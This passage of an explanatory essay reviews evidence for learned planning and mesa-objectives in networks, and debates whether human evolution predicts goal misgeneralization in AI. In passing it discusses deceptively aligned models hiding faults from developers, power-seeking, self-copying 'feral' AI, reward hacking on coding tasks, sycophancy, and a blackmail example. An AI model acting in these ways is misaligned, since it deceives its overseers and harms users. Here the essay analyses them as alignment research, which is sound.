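The first is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal *R*, averaged over possible goals. The second is the probability of the path if the agent is following a fixed policy *d* that wasn't optimized for a goal, averaged over such policies. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or policy was beforehand. On a small grid, an agent that went reliably to its target's old location had a probability above 0.99 of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorized a route, and got lost when it started from somewhere else, had a probability of about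 0.07.

The test distinguishes a competent agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one, as intended. But it uses only the agent's path as evidence, so it can't distinguish a planner from a set of rules that produces the same path. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The definition Shah and colleagues use also doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally.

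Harder tests can provide some evidence about whether an agent plans. In a level where the only way to the right begins with a long detour to the left, an agent with the three rules above would get stuck at the first wall, while a planner could find the way round. If the CoinRun agent took the detour on its first attempt, it would be more likely that it was planning. But if a few of its training levels had contained detours, it could instead have learned a fourth rule for handling them.

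## Looking for search inside trained networks

Researchers can't tell from behavior alone whether an agent plans or follows suitable rules, so they have begun to examine what trained networks compute. They use probes to read information, such as an agent's next move, from a network's internal activity. They also intervene by changing that activity while the network runs and observing the effect on its behavior.

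A probe can find information that the network never uses, or that involves no planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) points out that if a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, but counting in twos doesn't take a plan. Interventions are better evidence, though a larger effect isn't always a better result. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studied methods that copy part of a language model's internal state from one input into another and learn which part to copy. Copying the learned part often changed the output more than copying the whole state, even though the whole state includes that part. Most of the excess arose because the method selects parts that have large effects.

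A network that represents future states doesn't necessarily meet the 2019 definition. It might not compare alternatives, or it might compare them without scoring them on any objective that researchers can locate. Researchers need separate evidence for each of these three conditions.

### Networks that play Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 900,000 levels without giving it the rules or any built-in search. The network has a memory and three layers, which it runs through three times before each move.

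The agent solved 99% of levels it hadn't seen before. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate barely fell on levels with seven. Making it wait for a few steps at the start of harder levels raised its success rate by about 5%, although the board didn't change during the wait. You would expect this if it was using the time to plan. Guez and colleagues called their approach "behaviourist" because they judged planning by what the agent did, not by how its network worked.

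In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look inside a network of the same design. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets, though often with a flaw.

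The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and became more accurate when the agent had to wait before moving. In some levels, the network laid out a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that even a smaller version of the network, with a single layer that runs once per move, seems to have a plan that it refines while it waits, though this plan covers only the near future.

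To test whether the agent acts on its plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then changed the network's activity so that it represented "never" on squares along the short route and represented the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The success rate depended on which of the three layers they changed:

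| Long route for | Interventions based on probes | Random changes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The decoded plan helps cause the agent's behavior. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of examples in which one route replaced another.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much more about how the network builds its routes. The network's memory contains 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each corresponding to the board. In many of these channels, a high number on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The researchers classified 59 channels as holding the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while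 doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did the same to a random 37 of the 59, which cut it by 41.3%.

The network begins with short stretches of route next to the boxes and targets. Its connections extend each stretch square by square, going straight where possible and turning otherwise. When a route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back from the wall along the route and erase it, so that another route can replace it. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

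Taufeeque and colleagues tested both mechanisms. When they made the numbers at certain walls positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a couple of steps, but cutting the connections between the two directions left both routes active. This is good evidence that the network compares alternatives. They also found the route-building connections and the competition between routes in four other networks they trained separately.

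### A chess network without its search program

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the tree search. The network processes each position once and proposes a move, and it still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

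Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't, because those were the most likely to require looking ahead. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. For each position, they made a slightly altered version, chosen because it changed this network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. The network keeps separate activity for each of the 64 squares, and they copied the activity for one square from the altered position into the original.

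The square where the player's second move would land turned out to be unusually important. Copying its activity in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, where

$$\text{log odds} = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and *p* is the probability that the network gives to the move. A fall of 1.88 takes a move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most important other square in each puzzle produced an average fall of only 0.55, which takes a move from 50% to about 37%.

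A probe could also read the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random parameters. Jenner and colleagues found a single connection that often carries information from the square of the second move to the square of the first. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million similar ones, to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles.

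These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in hard puzzles that it solves. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether it compares different lines of play. Look-ahead is also less surprising in this network than in the Sokoban agent, because its developers trained it to imitate the results of a tree search by an earlier version. Training therefore directly favored moves that a searcher would choose.

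Later work gives some evidence that the network compares sequences of moves. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position. Search requires considering several sequences, but the network would also have to prefer the one with the best result.

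A network that looks ahead may still not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", to see whether look-ahead failed or something else overrode it. The paper's subtitle attributes the override to "learned priors", roughly assumptions about which moves tend to be good. Researchers who find a search procedure in a network therefore still have to check how often it determines what the network does.

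### Language models that prepare for a word

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. To write a rhyming couplet, it could choose the rhyme early and build the line towards it, or write most of the line and then look for a word that fits. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", the model wrote a second line comparing his hunger to "a starving rabbit".

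*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that one of Anthropic's models identifies possible rhymes before it begins a line of verse, and that these shape the whole line. In one experiment, Anthropic changed the model's internal representation of the planned word, and both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. Anthropic acknowledges that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

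Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five openly available Qwen-3 models, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if its representation of a future word caused it to write both that word and earlier words that fit it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes the noun.

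Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it should have, getting it right more than 80% of the time. In a similar task, smaller models could work out the answer but didn't prepare for it, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". Switching off the internal features for the planned noun made the models worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making these features five times as active often corrected it. The same interventions made almost no difference when "a" was correct, presumably because the models choose "a" by default.

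The feature for "accountant" seems to favor "an" partly through intermediate features that select the article, and not only directly because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding the model's other features fixed, and the interventions then had much less effect.

The Qwen-3 models planned much less when they wrote couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line led the larger models to end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. That is a moderate success, since they rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any intervention. But the models didn't choose the earlier words of the second line to lead to the new rhyme. When steered towards that rhyme, a model was just as likely to produce it after the original words as after the words it wrote while steered. Usually, these models seem to retrieve the required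 sound near the end of the line and then find a word that fits. In a few couplets, the largest model did plan a short phrase, such as "in the night".

The difference between having a rhyme available and using it also appears in other models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where replacing the network's activity changes the rhyme. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that Gemma2 9B has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", which is active at the line break before the second line. Changing the activity there can change the rhyme. Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size, has a similar feature, but it isn't active at the line break, and intervening there doesn't change the rhyme.

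Hanna and Ameisen suggest that standard training does little to encourage planning in language models. The model predicts each word from the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" and the model continues from there. Reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own words, may encourage planning more. Since developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, the weak planning in these fairly small models is a poor guide to what larger ones do.

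None of these findings requires a model to predict and compare the lines that different rhymes would lead to. Several candidate words can be active at once, and the model can use the most active one.

### Optimization that only makes predictions

Researchers also use "mesa-optimization" in a different sense. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, proposed that a transformer trained to predict the next item in a sequence learns to fit a small model to that sequence as it reads. It does this by adjusting a temporary set of numbers in its internal activity, while its own parameters stay fixed.

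Suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and the temporary model assumes that each number is *w* times the one before. Its error on the sequence is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(2 - w)^2 + (4 - 2w)^2\big]$$

and each step of gradient descent moves *w* a little way down the slope. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1, *w* becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it gets closer and closer to 2. The prediction for the next number is 4*w*, so it goes from 0 to 4, 6 and 7 on its way to 8.

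Von Oswald and colleagues showed mathematically that a simplified transformer can run this kind of procedure, and they reported evidence that trained transformers do so. Nobody programmed the procedure into those networks, so it fits the idea of an optimizer produced by another optimizer. *MesaNet* (2025), by contrast, builds the optimization into the architecture, using a layer that fits the best available model to the sequence while the network is running. In this respect it is closer to TreeQN, whose designers supplied the tree search, than to a network that learned to search by itself.

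Fitting a model to a sequence is optimization, but it isn't the pursuit of a goal in the world. The transformer searches for a value of *w* that describes numbers it has already seen, not for an action that would make the next number larger or easier to predict. Likewise, fitting a better model to rainfall records helps a forecaster predict rain more accurately but doesn't make her prefer dry weather. Taufeeque and colleagues also write that this kind of regression isn't agentic behavior.

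The distinction matters for inner alignment because the worry is that a system will use its abilities to bring about the wrong outcome. A transformer that fits the wrong kind of model will make bad predictions, but it won't look for ways to defend or extend them. A system could use in-context fitting as part of a larger planner, but that planner would need a goal of its own.

### Has anyone found a mesa-objective?

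The clearest objective is in the networks that don't pursue anything in the world. The table grades each finding on the three conditions:

| Network | Represents future states | Compares alternatives | Scores them on an objective that can be located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | yes | yes, between routes | partly |
| Leela, without its search program | yes, in hard puzzles | some evidence | not shown |
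| Claude 3.5 Haiku, writing couplets | yes, the rhyming word | has several candidates, but comparison not shown | not shown |
| Qwen-3 models | yes, but mostly over short distances | not shown | not shown |
| Transformers fitting a sequence | only by predicting what comes next | adjusts one estimate repeatedly | yes, prediction error |

Taufeeque and colleagues go further, claiming to have answered "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist, with the Sokoban network as their example. They argue that the numbers in its path channels work somewhat like scores. Targets produce positive numbers and obstacles produce negative ones. These numbers spread along the routes, and the network usually selects the route with the stronger numbers.

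These scores don't match the training reward. The network earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it lost 1 for removing a box and 0.1 for every step. A twelve-step solution is therefore worth 0.4 points less than an eight-step one, but the numbers in the path channels don't reflect this difference. The network usually picks the shorter route only because routes grow at a limited speed, so a shorter one tends to connect a box to a target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

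"Take whichever route connects first" is therefore a proxy for "take the fewest steps". The two normally agree, and when they differ the agent loses only a fraction of a point, so this is a very mild case of pseudo-alignment. Researchers can still see part of the mechanism behind the network's choices and compare it with the reward that shaped it.

It is less clear whether the network *represents* an objective. No part of it seems to score finished routes. It favors short routes because of how the routes grow, much as water reaches the nearest drain first without measuring distances. The network does have a critic, which Taufeeque and colleagues think probably estimates future reward by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the critic's estimate reflects the route's length, but the mechanism that chooses the route doesn't use that estimate. Treating the critic as the network's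 objective would be the same mistake as with the CoinRun agent.

A stronger test would be to change only the supposed objective. A journey planner told to minimize fuel instead of time will find fuel-efficient routes as competently as it found quick ones. If researchers could make a similar change inside the Sokoban network, so that it planned equally good routes to squares that aren't targets, they would have strong evidence that it has an objective separate from the rest of its machinery. Without such a test, calling the network or a human a mesa-optimizer is reasonable on a loose reading of the 2019 definition but premature on a strict one.

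## What the human example says about AI training

Writers on AI risk use the human example to support three claims of very different strength. The first is that selecting systems by one criterion can produce a system that pursues something else. The second is that this usually happens, at least when the system is intelligent. The third is that an advanced AI will stop serving the goals its developers trained it for as its abilities grow.

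One case is enough for the existence claim, and critics of the human example commonly grant it. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it.

Yudkowsky has defended the frequency claim by pointing out that humans are the only known general intelligence produced by an outer optimization process, and that they don't pursue the criterion behind that process. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that most people don't care about genetic fitness in any deep sense, but care about proxies such as friendship, love and children. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character makes the bolder prediction that the goals of the first human-level AI won't resemble the criterion used to train it at all. The other replies that people train networks for very specific tasks all the time and get what they trained for.

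A single case says little about frequency. Suppose someone has no idea how often such processes produce the wrong goal, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After *n* cases with *k* failures, she should put the chance that the next one fails at

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

With one failure in one case, her estimate is 2/3, not far from the 1/2 she started with. Ten comparable successes would lower it to 2/13, or about 15%. Defenders of the frequency claim must therefore rely mainly on a reason to expect the wrong goal, such as the argument that many goals fit the same training record. That argument doesn't depend on the human example.

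Soares gave the prediction its best-known form in 2022, when he described a "sharp left turn". He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will generalize far beyond its training, to fields such as physics and bioengineering, while its alignment fails to generalize with them. In the human example, brains that evolved among foragers turned out to be capable of chemistry and rocketry, but the people who did these things didn't become any keener to spread their genes.

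A common explanation for the difference is that experience corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. A hunter who is mistaken about where the deer are goes hungry, whatever she wants the meat for. But if she wants status rather than descendants, nothing on the hunt will change that. Yudkowsky also stresses that human desires diverged from fitness long after people began to farm, when contraception and many other technologies arrived in a short time. If AI followed the same pattern, tests on weaker systems might not reveal the problem.

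### Evolution or a lifetime?

All three claims compare AI training with natural selection. Some critics think training is more like the learning a person does in one lifetime. Steve Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares the human genome to the code programmers write to train a network. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Training then corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained network to an adult's way of thinking.

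| AI development | Counterpart if training is like evolution | Counterpart if training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Developers write the code and choose the reward | none | natural selection shapes the genome |
| Gradient descent | natural selection | learning within a lifetime |
| Training objective | inclusive fitness | the brain's own reward signals |
| Trained network | the human brain | an adult's mind |

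Gradient descent adjusts a network directly, much as learning changes a brain, whereas natural selection acts only on genes, and the brain then learns most of what it knows. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that a wide gap between fitness and human values is easy to predict from this two-level process. Developers don't train AI that way, so he thinks the gap is no evidence about what AI will value.

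Pope also rejects comparing modern life to the blue doors in the maze example. The maze agent had already learned its goal when the doors changed, whereas people today learn what to want while growing up with things like chocolate and television. Pope sees foragers and office workers as the results of separate training runs in different environments, so it is no surprise that they behave differently.

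This is mostly right, but some people met the new conditions as adults. A woman born in 1930 was about 30 when the contraceptive pill came into use. She had already formed her wishes about sex and children, and the pill gave her a new way to act on them. One critic adds that Pope's point isn't reassuring even if it's correct. If a system's values depend heavily on the details of its latest training, developers can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on the next, because they will train the next one on different data.

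The lifetime comparison also changes what kind of failure contraception illustrates. If natural selection corresponds to the developers, the brain's reward signals correspond to the reward function they write. Those signals reward sex and sweetness rather than descendants, so the mismatch looks more like an outer alignment problem. AI developers face that problem too, for example when they reward a model for passing a set of tests.

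There is still an inner gap, because people don't simply maximize their brain's reward. Suppose a machine could stimulate your reward system more strongly than anything in ordinary life, but using it would kill your sister. Most people would refuse, even if they knew they would feel no guilt afterwards. People sometimes also refuse substitutes that harm nobody. A reader of *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger dynomight, observes that a pill that gave people the sensations of sex without children would be socially acceptable, but that one that gave them the joys of parenthood without a child sounds deeply wrong.

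This gap is smaller than the one between human values and fitness. People's values usually have a lot to do with what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs won't want to get rid of them if she becomes rich and powerful. By analogy, an AI would probably come to value things connected with reward in its training, without caring about reward as such. But those might not be what its developers intended. Parents who praise their daughter whenever she practices the piano may raise a woman who loves music, one who craves praise, or one who never plays again after she leaves home.

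The lifetime comparison also has the advantage of offering billions of cases, whereas humans evolved only once. However, these cases aren't independent, since nearly all people share the same basic brain design and reward system. Byrnes expects developers to ignore most of that reward system and write their own, so human values could be a poor guide to what their systems would learn. He also thinks there are very difficult inner alignment problems whichever comparison is right. The lifetime comparison therefore gives a reason to discard the frequency estimate drawn from evolution, but not to replace it with a low one.

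Byrnes mainly argued that developers were unlikely to create AGI the way evolution created the brain. He defined that approach by three features: an automated search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is itself the AGI, able to work with the search switched off. People who wanted to fly studied birds and aerodynamics, then built something and improved it, rather than breeding generations of flying machines. Byrnes likewise expected people to design the learning algorithm themselves, and he thought AGI would probably keep learning while it worked, as humans do.

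Current language models fit the comparison with evolution better than this suggests. People designed their learning algorithm, but gradient descent determined how the trained network turns a question into an answer, which it normally does without further changes to its parameters. Byrnes knew this about GPT-3, an early language model, but doubted that such a network could become an AGI by itself. If he is wrong about that, his argument against the comparison is much weaker. Pope's argument about the two levels doesn't depend on whether Byrnes is right.

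### Why human abilities grew so quickly

Pope attributes the human "left turn" to people beginning to pass on what they learned. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies. A brain that makes two small updates per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while natural selection takes a single step. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of this, learning accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. So human abilities could rise sharply without any sudden improvement in the brain.

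AI developers have no such wasted learning to put to use. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training millions of short-lived learners and deleting them after each small improvement to the design. Pope mentions a method with inner and outer levels of learning, where the inner level used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from its accidents, because they wouldn't use landmines anyway.

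This is a good reason not to expect the cause of the human jump to produce one in AI, but a jump could have another cause. Pope himself says that AI systems could cause one by speeding up AI research or by collecting new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than human culture was and easier to study in advance. A critic replied that both are very much like culture, since each generation would produce the knowledge that trains the next. Even a jump smaller than 100,000-fold would cause trouble if it outpaced the developers' ability to notice and correct mistakes.

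Pope addresses whether alignment would survive such a jump by pairing eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and expects no serious conflict in any of the 88 pairs. For example, a technique that uses human ratings to improve a model's answers should still work after someone finds a more efficient way to train the model. This is some evidence that alignment techniques are robust, but the listed advances are things like better-tuned training settings and ways to use less memory. Soares's prediction is about an AI that can do things no earlier system could, and compatibility with small improvements is much weaker evidence about that case.

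The human case also fits poorly with the idea that systems drop their goals as their abilities grow. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, dynomight divides reproductive success into seven sub-goals and scores how strongly modern people still pursue each, compared with their ancestors. Status gets 10 out of 10, avoiding hunger and cold gets 9.5, parenting gets 7, and friendship and family get 6. The average is 8.2. The scores are admittedly made up, but it is hard to dispute that people have gained enormous abilities and still want most of what foragers wanted.

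Those wants no longer serve fitness as well as they did, partly because people are intelligent, according to dynomight. People who can plan can find ways to get what they want without the consequences that used to come with it, as when people with a taste for sugar invent calorie-free sweeteners. So the human example gives little support to the prediction that an AI will abandon goals it really has. It gives more support to the prediction that an AI will never have quite the goals its developers intended, and will be able to act on the difference only when it is more capable.

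### What developers can do that selection can't

Genes can't easily specify an abstract goal. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* goes further, saying no genome can guarantee that an adult organism will want something highly abstract, whatever environment it grew up in. On this view, evolution's failure shows at most that developers would fail if they could choose only a network's architecture and a few training settings. But developers can also train every connection in the network.

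But natural selection seems to have given people a desire for status, even though status is fairly abstract and can come from hunting, piety or a job title. Developers also have limited control. Nobody knows which parameter values would make a network want to be honest, so developers reward answers that look honest and accept whatever network results. Even so, selection had a handicap that gradient descent doesn't have. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about how often training will fail, though it still supports the existence claim.

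A related objection is that selection couldn't favor a desire for fitness among early humans, because none of them had the concept. Language models, by contrast, learn about honesty, kindness and helpfulness from human writing before developers train them to behave that way.

Biologists know what inclusive fitness is but don't have unusually large families because of it, so understanding a goal doesn't make anyone adopt it. This is weak evidence about AI training, though, because selection has had only a few generations to act on people who understood fitness, whereas gradient descent can act on a model that already has the relevant concepts. A stronger reason to doubt that a model will adopt the intended goal is that it has other concepts too, including "what the grader will like". A helpful answer and an answer that merely looks helpful often get the same score, so training may not favor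 one goal over the other.

The concepts can also be vague. Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people disagree about whether drugs, junk food and abortion count as harmful. A model trained to avoid harm could therefore learn any of several goals, and some people would consider each one wrong. The objection shows that developers have a much better chance than natural selection had, but not that they will usually succeed.

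Developers can also choose a model's training data and inspect the model. They can anticipate a change and train for it, as when researchers moved a few of the coins in CoinRun. Natural selection has no foresight, so it couldn't prepare people for sperm banks. If something goes wrong, developers can retrain a model within months, while selection needs many generations to change a desire.

All of these remedies have limits. Developers can prepare a model only for situations that they think of or that their data happen to cover. They can inspect some of a network's plans, but they can't yet read off its objective. And they will retrain a model only if they notice a fault, which a deceptively aligned model would try to hide. This objection matters most for the prediction, because the human story depends on changes that came too fast for selection to correct. If AI abilities grow gradually and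 failures are visible, developers have opportunities to correct problems that selection didn't have, but they lose much of that advantage if abilities grow suddenly or models can hide their failures.

### Selected for usefulness

Some people draw a different lesson from evolution: that AI will be selfish. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems themselves. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection: individuals must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents. Competing AI systems meet these conditions because companies abandon some models and base new ones on others. Hendrycks concluded that the survivors would tend to be deceptive and seek power.

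Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same conditions. Breeders choose which dogs reproduce, and they have made many breeds gentle and obedient. Selection favors selfishness mainly when nobody chooses the winners. People still decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, so Boudry and Friederich think AI is closer to a domesticated species than to a wild one. They don't take "domesticated" to mean "safe", since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

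Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies towards dangerous systems even if nobody wants them. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its developers don't understand it well. But breeders didn't understand genetics either, and they still produced tame animals, though some of their experiments went wrong and sometimes produced, for example, poisonous potatoes.

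Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" and began to copy themselves and compete without human control. This could start in a way that dynomight worries about. If AI systems exchange messages, the ones that spread most may be those telling readers to copy their code to more servers, not those telling them to obey people. That would be selection among ideas, without anyone choosing which ones spread.

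Heylighen likewise argues that AI lacks the drives that make animals compete. Living things have to maintain themselves, and natural selection has given them internal proxies for what helps or harms their survival, such as a bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. People select language models for usefulness rather than survival, so Heylighen expects the models to be submissive, even to the point of slavishly pleasing their users.

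That is a good answer to anyone who expects AI to want power because humans do. But it leaves the existence claim untouched, and Heylighen's own example supports it. Flattery isn't the same as usefulness. Heylighen describes chatbots that encouraged disturbed users in their delusions, sometimes with fatal results. If people select models for usefulness and get models that try to please, they have selected for one thing and got a proxy for it. (A model can also flatter people out of habit, without having any goal.)

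The prediction doesn't depend on evolved drives either. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. For example, a person who wants to cure malaria and a person who wants to own every stamp both have a reason to get rich. Boudry and Friederich explicitly set this argument aside.

Heylighen tries to answer this by arguing that no agent could work out how to remove every obstacle to its goal, because there are too many possibilities to consider. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can go in 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, different ways. Intelligent systems cope by considering only options that seem relevant, and language models learn what is relevant from human writing, which is full of human values. Heylighen says a model asked to design a paperclip factory will never suggest making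 the paperclips out of people.

The calculation would also rule out human plans that succeed. People save money, win elections and start wars without being able to list every obstacle, and an AI that wanted more resources could likewise get them using ordinary rules of thumb. The point about human writing is stronger, because a model that imitates people will mostly choose means that people would consider, though these include bad ones. Heylighen gives the example of a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the user's boss, and proposes training models to refuse such methods. Reinforcement learning can also reward methods that human writers would condemn, as it did when models learned to cheat on coding tasks.

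### Analogy and direct evidence

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence should replace broad comparisons as soon as it becomes available. For example, it would be absurd to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine by noting that most wars kill or injure fewer than a million people. In 2005, evolution may have been a reasonable guide to what trained AI would do, but researchers can now train a network, change its surroundings and see what it does.

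The post doesn't discuss particular experiments, and the results of existing ones are mixed. Agents have pursued corners instead of cheese and keys instead of chests, but slightly more varied training has often prevented such mistakes. These experiments are still better evidence than the human case about how often training goes wrong, because they use networks trained by gradient descent and show which conditions make failure more or less likely.

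Pope's further conclusion, that forecasters have no reason to mention evolution at all, is too strong. If people devoted their lives to spreading their genes, optimists about AI would surely cite this as evidence for their view, so the fact that people don't must be at least slight evidence against it. It may be very weak evidence, given how much natural selection differs from gradient descent.

One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* defends the example more modestly, saying that a good training score doesn't show how a system achieved it, and that evolution illustrates this point but isn't needed to support it. The post's answer to this kind of defense is that a comparison too weak to prove a conclusion only gives people a false sense of understanding. That complaint is fair when someone presents the human case as a description of how AI training works, but an example can also suggest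 what to test.

The comparison with Ukraine is less helpful for the prediction, which concerns AI systems that nobody has built. Those systems are more like a future war than the current one, and *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that past wars are a reasonable starting point for estimating the casualties of a war that hasn't begun. For a model slightly more capable than today's, tests on today's models are a much better guide than human evolution. Those tests are less informative about systems that differ more from anything researchers have tested, but the human example is no more reliable in those cases.
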